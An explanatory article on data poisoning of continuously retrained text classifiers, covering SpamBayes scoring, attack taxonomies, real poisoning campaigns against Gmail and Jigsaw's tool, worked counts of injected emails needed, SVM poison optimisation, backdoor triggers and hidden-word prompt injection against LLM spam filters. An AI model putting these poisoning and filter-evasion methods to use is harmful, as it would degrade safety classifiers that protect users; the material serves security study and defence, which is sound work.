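# Poisoning text classifiers that are retrained continuously: how many injected samples it takes

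## What is a poisoning attack on a classifier that keeps being retrained?

A text classifier is a program that labels text, such as marking an email as spam or legitimate, or a comment as toxic or acceptable. It learns from training data, which are examples that already have labels. In a data poisoning attack, someone puts crafted examples in the training data so that the resulting classifier makes mistakes. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and the first against a spam filter was in 2008.

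Poisoning matters most for classifiers that keep being retrained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining on new input as typical of spam filters, virus detectors and network monitors. Much of that input comes from strangers, including some of the people the classifier is meant to stop.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, gives the example of an organisation that runs SpamBayes, a free spam filter, on all its users' incoming mail and retrains it every week or so on the mail everyone received. If the retraining happens on Sunday night, any mail that arrived that week can change how the filter sorts mail from Monday on.

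### From an email to a verdict

Software first has to turn an email into numbers, called features. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe three common ways to do this: a yes-or-no entry for each token (a word or word-like string), the frequency of each word relative to its frequency in ordinary language, or a count of every run of n characters. All three discard most of the meaning. For example, the paper compares the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" with the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same set of words, so a filter that records only which words are present can't distinguish them.

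SpamBayes works from the presence of tokens. For each token w it compares the share of spam emails in the training data that contain w, call it s(w), with the share of legitimate emails ("ham") that contain it, h(w):

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

If "invoice" occurs in 5% of the spam and 20% of the ham, its score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which is evidence that an email containing it is ham. A token that appears in only a few training emails is poor evidence, so SpamBayes moves its score towards a preset starting value. The adjustment shrinks as more training emails contain the token. To classify a new email, SpamBayes takes the most informative tokens, sums the logarithms of their scores (and, separately, of one minus each score) and converts the sums into a single number between 0 and 1. With the default settings that Nelson and colleagues report, it labels the email ham if this number is at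 most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

Many other classifiers are simpler still. They give each feature a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. A toy filter might have two features, with every "free" adding 2 points and every "meeting" subtracting 3, and label anything above 1.5 as spam. An email that contains "free" twice scores 4 and goes to the spam folder. If it also contains "meeting" once, it scores 1 and reaches the inbox. On a chart of "free" counts against "meeting" counts, the points that score exactly 1.5 form a straight line, called the decision boundary, with spam on one side and ham on the other. A real filter has thousands of features, so its boundary is a surface, which may bend in a neural network because the features are also learned. The boundary still separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. Training sets the weights,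 so the training data determine where the boundary lies.

A spam filter marks a message as spam when the message's score is above a cut-off, and it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate message marked as spam, and a false negative is spam that the filter lets through. Operators rarely treat the two as equal. Meyer (2005), in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, needed a single cut-off for a public test of filters. He expected a value around 0.4 to give the best results but chose 0.6, because people generally consider a false positive many times worse than a false negative.

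### Why operators retrain, and on what

A spam filter gets worse if nobody updates it. SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* page advises users to train on recent email because both their interests and the look of spam change. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured the decay on about eight months of one person's mail. Their error figure amounts to the chance that the filter ranks a random legitimate email as more spam-like than a random spam. It was 0.02% after training on the month just before the test. With older training mail it was still small but five to ten times as high, at 0.2% for mail roughly six months old and 0.1% for mail roughly seven months old.

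With toxic comments, the change is often deliberate. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised comments in nine ways, such as writing "id10t" for "idiot", and ran existing detectors on them. Averaged over the disguises, the detectors lost between 14.4% and 35.8% of the accuracy they had on ordinary text. The commercial services in the test, Perspective API and OpenAI Moderation, each lost about a quarter.

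Operators retrain their classifiers in four main ways. The differences matter to an attacker because they determine which texts influence the classifier and for how long.

- **Everything kept so far.** Each round trains on the whole archive, and an email from two years ago weighs as much as yesterday's.
- **A sliding window.** Each round trains on the recent past only, and old messages drop out as new ones come in. In two of his test runs Meyer limited the data to the latest 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam emails.
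- **Incremental updates.** Each new message adjusts the classifier's parameters, and the operator then discards it. Martins da Cruz and Cormack call this the usual solution in spam filters.
- **Mistakes only.** The classifier trains on the messages that it got wrong, or, in SpamBayes' case, was unsure about. Meyer gives this as the regime that SpamBayes recommends to its users.

These methods overlap. SpamBayes stores little besides counts, so adding this week's emails to the counts gives the same filter as starting again from the full archive. This isn't true of a neural classifier. Kang and colleagues compared a detector trained on all the data so far with one updated on each new disguise in turn. After the ninth disguise, the detector trained on all the data averaged 85.88% accuracy and the updated one 78.26%, largely because each update eroded what the detector had learned from earlier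 ones. Training on mistakes is a rule about which messages to use, so an operator can combine it with any rule about how long to keep them, as Meyer did with his 2,000-message window.

It is also not settled which training regime filters best. Meyer reports that earlier tests always favoured training on mistakes over training on everything. In his own 2005 runs, however, the train-on-everything version did slightly better on the main error measure (0.172 against 0.209, where lower is better), though the two versions also split text into tokens differently.

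Retraining creates a security risk. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that an adversary can influence how a learner changes over time, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. NIST describes the same risk for attack detectors in industrial plants. Engineers retrain these detectors on operating data because the plant's normal readings drift, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensor readings during retraining can teach the detector to accept them.

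### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion is an older attack, in which spammers change the message to get it past the filter without changing the filter itself. They misspell the words that would give them away, or add words that the filter associates with ordinary mail. NIST classifies an attack as poisoning if it happens during training and as evasion if it happens once the model is in use.

A poisoning attack on the weekly mail filter takes longer than evasion, which needs no retraining round to work. The attacker sends crafted emails between Monday and Sunday, and they enter the training data under some label. On Sunday night, the retraining round computes new token scores from data that include these emails, so the filter has a different decision boundary from Monday. The attacker gains nothing until then, and the gain may come from a change in how the filter classifies messages the attacker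 never touched, such as a competitor's. Evasion usually takes less effort, and it seems to be what spammers mostly do. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that the known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be evasion attacks.

### The three axes of Barreno and colleagues

Most later work builds on the classification that the Berkeley group introduced in a 2006 paper and refined in 2010. It sorts attacks by three questions.

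The first concerns influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the classifier already makes. The second concerns the damage. An integrity attack gets unwanted texts through, as false negatives; an availability attack gets legitimate texts blocked, usually as false positives. The third is how particular the attacker is. A targeted attack aims at one text or a handful, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad class of them, with every degree in between. The combinations look like this for mail:

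| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Send harmless emails built from the words of one planned advert, so that the retrained filter lets the advert in | Do the same for an advert with many variants, any of which will serve |
| Causative, availability | Send spam full of a rival bidder's names and products, so that the retrained filter blocks the rival's bid | Send spam full of everyday words, so that the retrained filter blocks much of the normal mail |
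| Exploratory, integrity | Reword one chosen advert until the current filter passes it | Try rewordings of many adverts and use whichever gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury that inbox | Do the same to any of several inboxes in an organisation |

Poisoning attacks make up the causative half of the table, and the watch advert belongs in the top row of that half. The attacker sends the innocent version first, waits for the filter to train on it, and then sends the pitch. The attack fails if the pitch goes out before the filter is retrained. Barreno and colleagues add that an advert with heavily spam-like words, such as "Viagra", may be harder to get past the filter this way.

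Both the 2008 and the 2010 work reason that a spammer would want legitimate mail blocked because a user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off, and will then see the adverts too. In 2006 the group used "availability" for any flood of errors, both false positives and false negatives, that made the system unusable, but by 2010 they emphasised false positives. Huang and colleagues later added a third kind of damage, to privacy, in which an attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information from its training.

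Backdoor attacks don't fit neatly into the table. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the classifier to change its label only when a particular word or feature, the trigger, is present. A filter with a backdoor might sort everything correctly except emails that contain some odd phrase, which it always delivers. The attacker has to act twice, planting the examples before training and putting the trigger into the later message. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

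### What "how many samples" can mean

There are at least four ways to count an attacker's effort, and for one and the same attack they can give wildly different answers.

The simplest measure of an attack's size is the number of texts the attacker submits. Submitting more texts takes more accounts and sending capacity and raises the risk of a ban. This number can be much larger than the poison count, which is the number of crafted examples that end up in the training data. For example, if the operator trains only on the filter's mistakes, an attack email that the current filter sorts correctly never enters the data.

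The poison fraction is the poison count divided by the size of the training set, so it depends on the operator as much as on the attacker. A hundred poisoned emails make up 1% of a 10,000-email archive and 0.01% of a million-email one. In a 2,000-email window, the size of Meyer's, they make up 5% of the emails, and a tenth of the spam if all of them are labeled spam. A reader told that an attack "needs 1%" therefore also needs the size of the training set to work out how many emails the attacker must inject.

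The attacker's share of the training data also depends on whether it is measured in messages or words. In one of their experiments, Nelson and colleagues added 204 attack emails to a training set of 10,000, or about 2% by message count. But each attack email contained a list of some 90,000 words, so together they held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original set, or roughly 86% of all the words in the poisoned data. The message count is the more natural measure for SpamBayes, because its token scores depend on how many emails contain a word, and Nelson and colleagues argue that it is also the more visible one. It would be a poor guide to a comment section that cuts posts off after a few hundred characters, because an attacker would have to spread the same vocabulary over a great many posts.

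Repeated retraining complicates all of these counts. Suppose an attacker sends 50 emails a week for ten weeks and every one enters training. An archive that keeps everything holds all 500 poisoned emails by the end, while a four-week window never holds more than 200. A filter that updates incrementally holds none, because it discards each email after training on it, but every email has already affected its parameters. The poison count for such a filter can only mean the number of poisoned texts that have passed through it so far.

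## How do an attacker's texts enter the training set, and with what label?

A crafted email adds to the poison count only if the operator trains on it, and its effect on the classifier depends on its label at that point. In their SpamBayes experiments, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can send emails that the victim will use for training, which they called the contamination assumption. They limited the attacker in two ways. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but doesn't control the header, which holds details such as the sender and route, and the filter always trains on the attack emails as spam.

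The limit on headers matters because SpamBayes turns headers into tokens too. An attacker who could write them freely could also poison the tokens that identify a particular sender or mail server. Nelson and colleagues left the header empty in most of their attack emails, but copied whole headers from real spam for attacks aimed at one chosen email.

The rule about labels makes the assumption easier to believe, because the attack doesn't depend on anyone mislabeling an email. A user who sorts the mail by hand will correctly mark the attacker's emails as spam.

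### Why correctly labelled spam still does harm

SpamBayes counts every word in an email toward that email's label. In the earlier example, "invoice" scored 0.2 because it occurred in 5% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail. If the filter had trained on 1,000 emails of each kind, 50 of the spam emails contained the word. An attacker now sends 100 junk emails that each contain "invoice" among thousands of other everyday words, and the user correctly marks them all as spam. The word now occurs in 150 of 1,100 spam emails, or 13.6%, and its score rises to 0.136 / 0.336, about 0.41. SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so "invoice" no longer helps a real invoice reach the inbox. The same happens to the other everyday words in the attack emails.

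The label limits what kind of damage the attacker can do. Texts labelled as spam serve an availability attack. To get an advert delivered, the attacker needs its words to appear in emails labelled as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues did not test this case but expected it to allow more powerful attacks, which would put spam in the inbox. The attacker can either send emails that deserve the legitimate label, like the innocent version of the watch advert, or get spam mislabelled. How hard it is to get spam mislabelled depends mostly on who or what sets the labels.

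### Who sets the label

If an operator trains on all incoming mail, every email the attacker sends enters the training set. Nobody reads all the mail, so the easiest way to label it is to use the current filter's output, perhaps with corrections from users. An attacker who wants the spam label must then write something the filter already catches, and one who wants spam labeled as legitimate must get it past the filter. This can make the attack on "invoice" backfire, because an email full of everyday words may look legitimate to the current filter. If nobody corrects the label, those words will count less toward spam after retraining.

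Some systems that learn from traffic use no labels. *WAPP* (2026) deals with web firewalls that learn from live traffic which requests to permit, so that "the training population becomes part of the attack surface". An attacker only has to get the system to accept their requests as normal during the learning period. These firewalls aren't text classifiers of the kind discussed here, but a mail filter that treated all its incoming mail as legitimate training data would have the same weakness.

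Large mail services also train their filters on labels from users, who click "spam" or "not spam". The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has defined a message format for reporting mail wrongly marked as spam. To exploit these buttons, an attacker needs accounts that receive the crafted emails and then report them. With enough accounts, the attacker controls both the text and the label, which none of the other routes allows. The attacker may not have to write anything, since the same accounts can report a competitor's newsletter as spam.

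Honest users' labels are not perfectly reliable either. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 industry survey of people who had opened spam, in which 57% said they had done so because they weren't sure whether it was spam. The survey asked about opening messages, not reporting them, so it is weak evidence of how often these people mislabel messages.

Human moderators are harder to mislead because they read for meaning. They can't read everything, so the attacker's text must be among those they see, and they must then give it the label the attacker wants. Getting that label is easy if it is the correct one. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, labelled tweets containing company names and other innocent words that racists were using as code for ethnic and religious groups. They marked 1,048 tweets as hateful and 951 as benign. A tweet counted as hateful only if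 the word stood for a community and the tweet seemed to target that community, so a tweet that used the code words to warn off a racist counted as benign.

Magu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on carefully labelled tweets, using only which words each tweet contained. It was right about 79% of the time, but it flagged 236 of the 951 benign tweets, about a quarter, as hateful. Nobody had poisoned this data, so the errors show only how far such a classifier can depart from the moderators' judgement.

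An operator can also have a language model label the texts, and the attacker then has to get the model to assign the wrong label. The closest evidence comes from mail filters that use language models to classify messages directly. The Russian security magazine Хакер reports in *Спам-фильтры на основе ИИ можно обмануть с помощью старого трюка* (2026) that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 with random neutral words hidden in them. The recipient sees only the phishing message, but a language model often processes the hidden words too. In tests for *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), crafted text got spam past the filter when placed at the very start of the email, but had less effect further down.

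It is less clear how often this works on filters in use. Another security company, Sublime Security, found phishing emails that hid an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel in tiny type. "We did not see it work," one of its engineers said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, though he could imagine cases where it would. All these attackers were trying to get a message delivered, but if the same kind of model labels training data, a trick that misleads it would also put the message into the training set as legitimate. The same trick could work on many copies of the message, because one model labels them all, whereas a team of moderators may disagree about them.

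Finally, an operator may train only on the classifier's mistakes. Whoever corrects the mistake, usually a user, then supplies the label, and the attacker's email enters the training set only if it fools the current filter. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might manage to write emails that both fool the filter and poison it. Their everyday-word emails seem well suited to this, since a filter that hasn't yet trained on any may well take them for legitimate mail or be unsure, and the user will then mark them as spam. But each one that enters makes the next easier for the filter to recognise. Once the filter catches them all, no more get in, so training on mistakes may limit the size of this attack even if no one notices it.

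### From submissions to poison count

If an operator labels only a sample of the incoming texts, two rates determine how many the attacker must submit. One is the share of submitted texts that the operator picks for labelling, and the other is the share of those that get the label the attacker wants. Counting only texts with the wanted label as poison:

poison count = submissions × sampling rate × label rate

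On a hypothetical comment site, moderators label 1 comment in 50 and give 40% of the attacker's labeled comments the label the attacker wants. Both rates are invented. Each submission has a 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 chance of becoming a poisoned example, or 1 in 125, so 100 poisoned examples need 12,500 submissions on average. If the outcomes are independent, 12,500 submissions will produce at least 100 poisoned examples only about half the time. The attacker needs roughly 15,200 submissions to be about 97% sure of reaching 100.

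Moderators label 250 of the 12,500 comments, and the 150 that don't get the wanted label normally enter the training data too. Suppose the attacker wants to make an insulting phrase look acceptable. The phrase now appears in 100 comments labelled acceptable and 150 labelled toxic. If the data contain equal numbers of acceptable and toxic comments, and the phrase occurs nowhere else, SpamBayes' formula gives it a score of 0.6, on the toxic side, so the attack has made the phrase look worse. A label rate below half can therefore defeat this kind of attack as well as increase the number of comments it needs.

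Some attackers don't need their texts to be mislabelled. An attacker who wants the classifier to associate innocent words with toxicity can put those words in toxic comments, and close to 100% of the sampled comments might then get the label the attacker wants. At the same sampling rate of about 2%, it would take about 5,000 submissions to get 100 poisoned examples into the training set. If the operator trained on every message and labelled them all correctly, it would take only 100.

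When texts enter the training set through user reports, the attacker chooses the label, and the main expense is accounts. If the operator counts only a few reports from each user (a defence discussed later), further reports from the same accounts have no effect. If it counts only one per account, the attacker needs 100 accounts to inject 100 poisoned examples.

### Attempts on real systems

The best-documented attempts used the "not spam" button. In a lawsuit against Boris Mizhen and others, Microsoft (2010) alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate, so that Hotmail would treat it that way. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages weren't spam, since many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. These are one side's allegations, and they leave open how much of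 any effect came from retraining a text classifier, because a mail service can use the same reports to decide which senders to trust.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes a variant that needs no hired staff. Spammers used bots to control many hijacked webmail accounts and had them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. According to the paper, this let the spammers' IP addresses go on sending for longer, a benefit that again concerns the sender's reputation at least as much as the wording of the emails.

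Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as not spam. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and said they aimed to shift the boundary that the classifier learns. This is good evidence that spammers try to poison a major text classifier through its retraining.

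Bursztein does not say how well the attempts worked or how many reports or accounts they involved, and he gives no error rates from before and after. Even if the attackers shifted a classifier, the effect on people's inboxes might have been small, because Gmail combined a linear classifier, a neural network, a reputation system and other methods. We therefore can't tell from these attempts how many samples it takes to poison Gmail.

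In 2016, users of the message board 4chan's /pol/ board launched "Operation Google" in response to Conversation AI, a tool for detecting abusive comments developed by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They replaced racial slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Skype". Couts explains in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that they planned to make the tool link these names with the slurs, so that Google would end up censoring its own name. Kantrowitz reports in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* that some participants pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as proof that racists could manipulate AI.

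This plan was close in design to the attack on SpamBayes. It used openly hateful posts that any moderator would label as hateful, each containing an everyday word. Others used the code to avoid detection, which is the purpose Magu and colleagues describe. The two aims conflict because the poisoning works only if the classifier learns the code, and the code then no longer hides the posts.

Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues measured how far the campaign spread in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* (2016). On 22 September 2016, the day of the call to action, "Google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its usual rate and "Skype" at almost double. The burst had died down by 26 September, though use of both words stayed somewhat above normal. On Twitter, where the organisers wanted the posts to go, their most successful hashtag peaked at five tweets out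 of 3,343,941 in one day's sample. This count misses people who used the code without hashtags, so the true number was probably higher, but it was probably still tiny next to the number of ordinary tweets that mention Google. Ordinary mentions in the training data would counteract the attack.

Nobody seems to have shown what happened to Conversation AI. Hine and colleagues measured posts, not the classifier, and did not establish whether any of the posts entered its training data. Couts predicted that the plan would fail because the tool could tell racist uses of "Google" from others, but he cites no test. There was some reason to doubt this at the time, because in a *Wired* journalist's trial, mentioned in the New Statesman, the tool scored the phrase "I shit you not" 98 out of 100 as a personal attack. Operation Google is evidence that a crowd will attempt this kind of poisoning, and that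 this crowd produced little of it on Twitter.

No comparable public account of an attack on a retrained text classifier seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place, because usually only the operator can see the training data. People still fake user feedback in bulk. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* reports that Reddit says it revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, though fake votes are usually meant to change what readers see rather than to poison a classifier.

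The recent poisoning attempts that did become public were aimed at chatbots. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to spread misleading or corrupted material online, hoping future models will train on it. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a web search, so the citations don't show that the propaganda changed any model during training.

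## How does an injected text move the decision boundary?

In SpamBayes, an injected email works by changing counts. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The token score, which compares a word's share of the spam with its share of the ham, is then

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

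An attack email that enters training as spam adds 1 to N_S, and adds 1 to N_S(w) for every word it contains. The ham counts don't change.

Robinson (2003), in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, devised the adjustment, called smoothing, that SpamBayes makes for rare words. Without it, a word that had appeared in one spam email and no ham would score exactly 1. The adjusted score is a weighted average of the raw score and a neutral value x:

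f(w) = (m·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (m + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training emails of either kind that contain w, and m is the weight of the neutral value, measured in emails. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and m = 1. In a message to SpamBayes' other developers, *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, Peters (2003) gave the weight in use as 0.45. With either weight, a few real emails outweigh the neutral value.

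Smoothing also stops a spammer from getting an advert delivered by adding a single word found only in ham. Without smoothing, such a word would score 0, as Nelson (2010) points out in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The filter multiplies scores together, so that one 0 would make the whole product 0.

### A common word and a rare word

Suppose the archive holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and an attacker gets 100 more emails into it, all labelled as spam. Each new email contains the same two words. One is a common word that was already in 500 ham and 50 spam emails. The other is a supplier's name that was in 5 ham emails and no spam.

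The common word was in 10% of the ham and 1% of the spam, so its raw score was 0.01 / 0.11 = 0.09. After the injection, it is in 150 of 5,100 spam emails, or 2.9%, and its score is 0.029 / 0.129 = 0.23, which still counts as evidence of ham. The supplier's name goes from a raw score of 0 to 0.0196 / 0.0206 = 0.95, which is strong evidence of spam. With m = 1, smoothing raises the name's starting score to 0.08 and hardly changes the other figures.

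A word becomes neutral when its share of the spam equals its share of the ham, h. Setting the two shares equal and solving for the number of attack emails, k, gives

k = (h·N_S − N_S(w)) / (1 − h)

This comes to 500 emails for the common word and about 5 for the supplier's name. An attacker can do damage before that point, because SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Calculated with smoothing, the two words compare as follows:

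| | In 500 ham and 50 spam emails | In 5 ham and no spam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Score after 100 attack emails | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Attack emails until the filter ignores the word | 304 | 4 |
| Attack emails until the word counts as evidence of spam | 824 | 8 |

The number needed therefore depends on how much clean evidence the filter already has about the word. (Words that are absent from the clean data are the extreme case, discussed later.)

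Evidence that a word indicates ham has to be measured as a share of the ham, not as a count of emails. Peters imagined a user who had trained the filter on 30,000 ham emails and only 100 spam, with the word "fudge" in 100 of the ham and none of the spam. The word scored 0.002. If one of the spam emails had contained it, it would have scored 0.75, because the 100 ham emails were only a third of 1% of the ham, whereas one email was 1% of the spam. An attacker whose emails go into the smaller class can therefore shift a word's score with very few of them.

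SpamBayes had an experimental option to reduce this sensitivity by trusting word scores less when the two classes were very unequal. With the option on, the same single email would have moved the score for "fudge" from 0.29 to 0.69. But Peters asked users to switch it off because those with very unbalanced data kept training the filter on more emails of the larger class and saw almost no effect. The option reduced the influence of every email, including those users relied on to correct the filter.

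### From word scores to a verdict

SpamBayes classifies an email by combining the scores of its most informative tokens, up to 150 of them. Nelson and colleagues give the calculation, which uses a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for combining independent tests. For n tokens it amounts to

A = 1 − χ²(−2·Σ ln f(w))

B = 1 − χ²(−2·Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + A − B) / 2

where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A is the probability that n numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have a product as small as that of the token scores. It is close to 0 for an email full of ham words. B is the same probability for one minus each score, and is close to 0 for an email full of spam words. The final score I is therefore near 0 for ham and near 1 for spam. If an email contains strong evidence of both kinds, A and B are both tiny and I is near 0.5.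 Robinson's example is a friend forwarding a spam email in order to talk about it.

Now take a legitimate email with ten informative words, some like the common word above and some like the supplier's name. Before the attack its score is below 0.001 whatever the mix. After 100 attack emails that contain all ten words, the result depends on how many of the words were rare:

| Informative words in the legitimate email | Score after the attack | Verdict |
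|---|---|---|
| 10 common | 0.04 | Ham |
| 5 common, 5 rare | 0.86 | Unsure |
| 4 common, 6 rare | 0.94 | Spam |

The cut-offs are the defaults, 0.15 and 0.9. A real email has more tokens than this example, including header tokens that the attack may leave almost unchanged, so blocking it may take more attack emails. The example still shows that an attack can fail against one email and succeed against another in the same inbox.

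### Which words the attacker should include

One email can shift the scores of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues observe that the scores of different words don't interact, so adding words to an attack email makes it longer but doesn't weaken its effect on the words already there. An email listing 90,000 words moves each word's score as far as an email containing only that word would.

Words that the attacker leaves out get slightly lower scores, because every attack email adds to the total number of spam emails. If the 100 attack emails had not contained the common word, its score would have fallen from 0.091 to 0.089.

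Including a word usually raises its score, but Nelson shows that the score can end up lower than if the attacker had left the word out, because one more email containing a rare word makes the filter rely less on the neutral value. With the default settings, this requires at least seven times as much spam as ham, and the required ratio rises with the number of attack emails. A word's score can also rise into the range that SpamBayes ignores, and dropping the word can then lower the score of the whole email. Nelson found that this can't happen if the email has more than 150 other informative tokens.

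If length didn't matter, the best attack email would therefore contain nearly every word. To describe how an attacker should choose words more selectively, Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows nothing about that email, so every word has the same probability and the attacker has to include them all, or at least a whole dictionary. In the focused attack, the attacker knows exactly what the email will say and includes only the words in it. This raises the email's score as much as the dictionary attack would, with a far shorter text.

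Most attackers know something in between, and they face a trade-off that Nelson describes. The scores of rare words are the easiest to shift, but those words seldom appear in future mail. In the example above, 100 attack emails raised the score of the supplier's name by 0.86 and the common word's score by only 0.14, but the name appeared in only one ham email in 1,000, compared with one in ten for the common word. Knowledge of the victim helps the attacker get around this trade-off. If the attacker knows that the supplier is about to send a bid, they can use the supplier's name, which is rare in the archive but almost certain to appear in the bid email. Nelson and colleagues left open which words are best for an attacker with partial knowledge and a limit on length.

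The number of emails an attacker needs also depends on how the filter counts words. SpamBayes counts a word once per email, however often the email repeats it. POPFile, another free filter, counted every repetition. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this by adding "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times to each of three spam emails. POPFile mildly associated these words with legitimate email, and together the repetitions outweighed everything else, so it let the spam through. When the user corrected the mistake, the words' spam counts jumped, and POPFile then marked a short, friendly email containing them as spam.

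The test shows that a filter can be poisoned through its user's corrections, but not how much ordinary mail three such emails would block, because the pair chose the words to match that one email. They suggested limiting how many times the filter counts a word in one message, which would remove the advantage of repeating words.

### When the classifier learns its weights together

SpamBayes calculates each word's score separately. Logistic regression and neural networks learn all their weights at once, and the effect of a poisoned text on them depends on what they currently predict for it.

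Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features x and converts it into a probability p that the text is spam:

z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is now the list of weights and b is a constant. If the label y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, the loss on one example is −y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p), which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as each weight changes:

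∂L/∂w = (p − y)·x

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss, so each example changes them in proportion to the classifier's error on it, p − y, times the size of its features.

The toy filter from the first section shows how this moves the boundary. It adds 2 points for every "free", subtracts 3 for every "meeting", and marks anything above 1.5 as spam, so b is −1.5 and the boundary lies at z = 0. A colleague's email with "free" twice and "meeting" once has z = −0.5 and reaches the inbox. An attacker sends an email that contains "meeting" twice, and it enters the training data labeled as spam. The filter gives it z = −7.5 and a spam probability of less than 0.1%, so the error is close to its maximum. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "meeting" rises from −3 to −2.8 and b rises to −1.4, which moves the colleague's email to z = −0.2. A second identical attack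 email moves it to about +0.1, and the filter blocks the colleague's email.

A spam email that the filter already recognises would have had almost no effect. If it contains "free" three times, the filter gives it a 98.9% probability of being spam, so the error is only 0.011. SpamBayes counts each word in an attack email in full, whatever else the email contains. Adding "Viagra" to a list of everyday words therefore doesn't weaken an attack on SpamBayes, but with logistic regression it reduces the error, so the email changes the weights of the other words less.

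Two attack emails were enough here because the toy filter updates on each new email and then discards it. A full retraining round passes over all the data many times, until the updates from all the examples cancel out. As poisoned emails move the boundary, the filter starts to misclassify clean emails, which then produce larger updates in the opposite direction. As with SpamBayes, moving the boundary therefore takes more poisoned emails when there is more clean evidence against the shift.

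The last layer of a typical neural classifier follows the same formula, but the features in x are learned, and each training example changes them too. A poisoned text can therefore affect how the classifier labels texts that share no words with it.

### Searching for the most damaging example

An attacker who knows how a classifier trains can search for the example that would do the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to do this for the support vector machine, or SVM, a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Training gives each example an influence between zero and a fixed cap, C. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary get zero, so a poisoned example has no effect unless it lies near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

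Biggio and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary training, in which the SVM finds the best boundary for the clean data plus the poisoned example. The outer one chooses the features of the poisoned example so that the resulting boundary has the largest loss on a separate set of clean examples. The difficulty is that any change to the poisoned example changes the outcome of training, which the attacker has to predict. Their procedure works like this:

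1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Use the mathematical conditions that a trained SVM satisfies to calculate how the boundary, and hence the loss on the separate set, would respond to a small change in the example.
4. Change the example slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, retrain, and repeat until the gain becomes negligible.

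The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, one optimised image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image it was optimised from had a much smaller effect. The training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it, so this is close to a worst case.

A randomly mislabelled example does less damage than a crafted one, even though the classifier's error on it may be just as large. Because it has the features of an ordinary text or image, much of its effect falls on features for which the clean data contain plenty of contrary evidence, or which hardly affect the predictions the attacker wants to change. Several random examples also push the boundary in different directions and partly cancel out. A crafted example concentrates its effect where the clean data contain the least contrary evidence and a small shift changes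 many predictions. It can also have unusually large feature values. Biggio and colleagues found that, with a straight boundary, the loss kept growing as the poisoned example moved further from the rest of the data, so they had to limit how far it could go.

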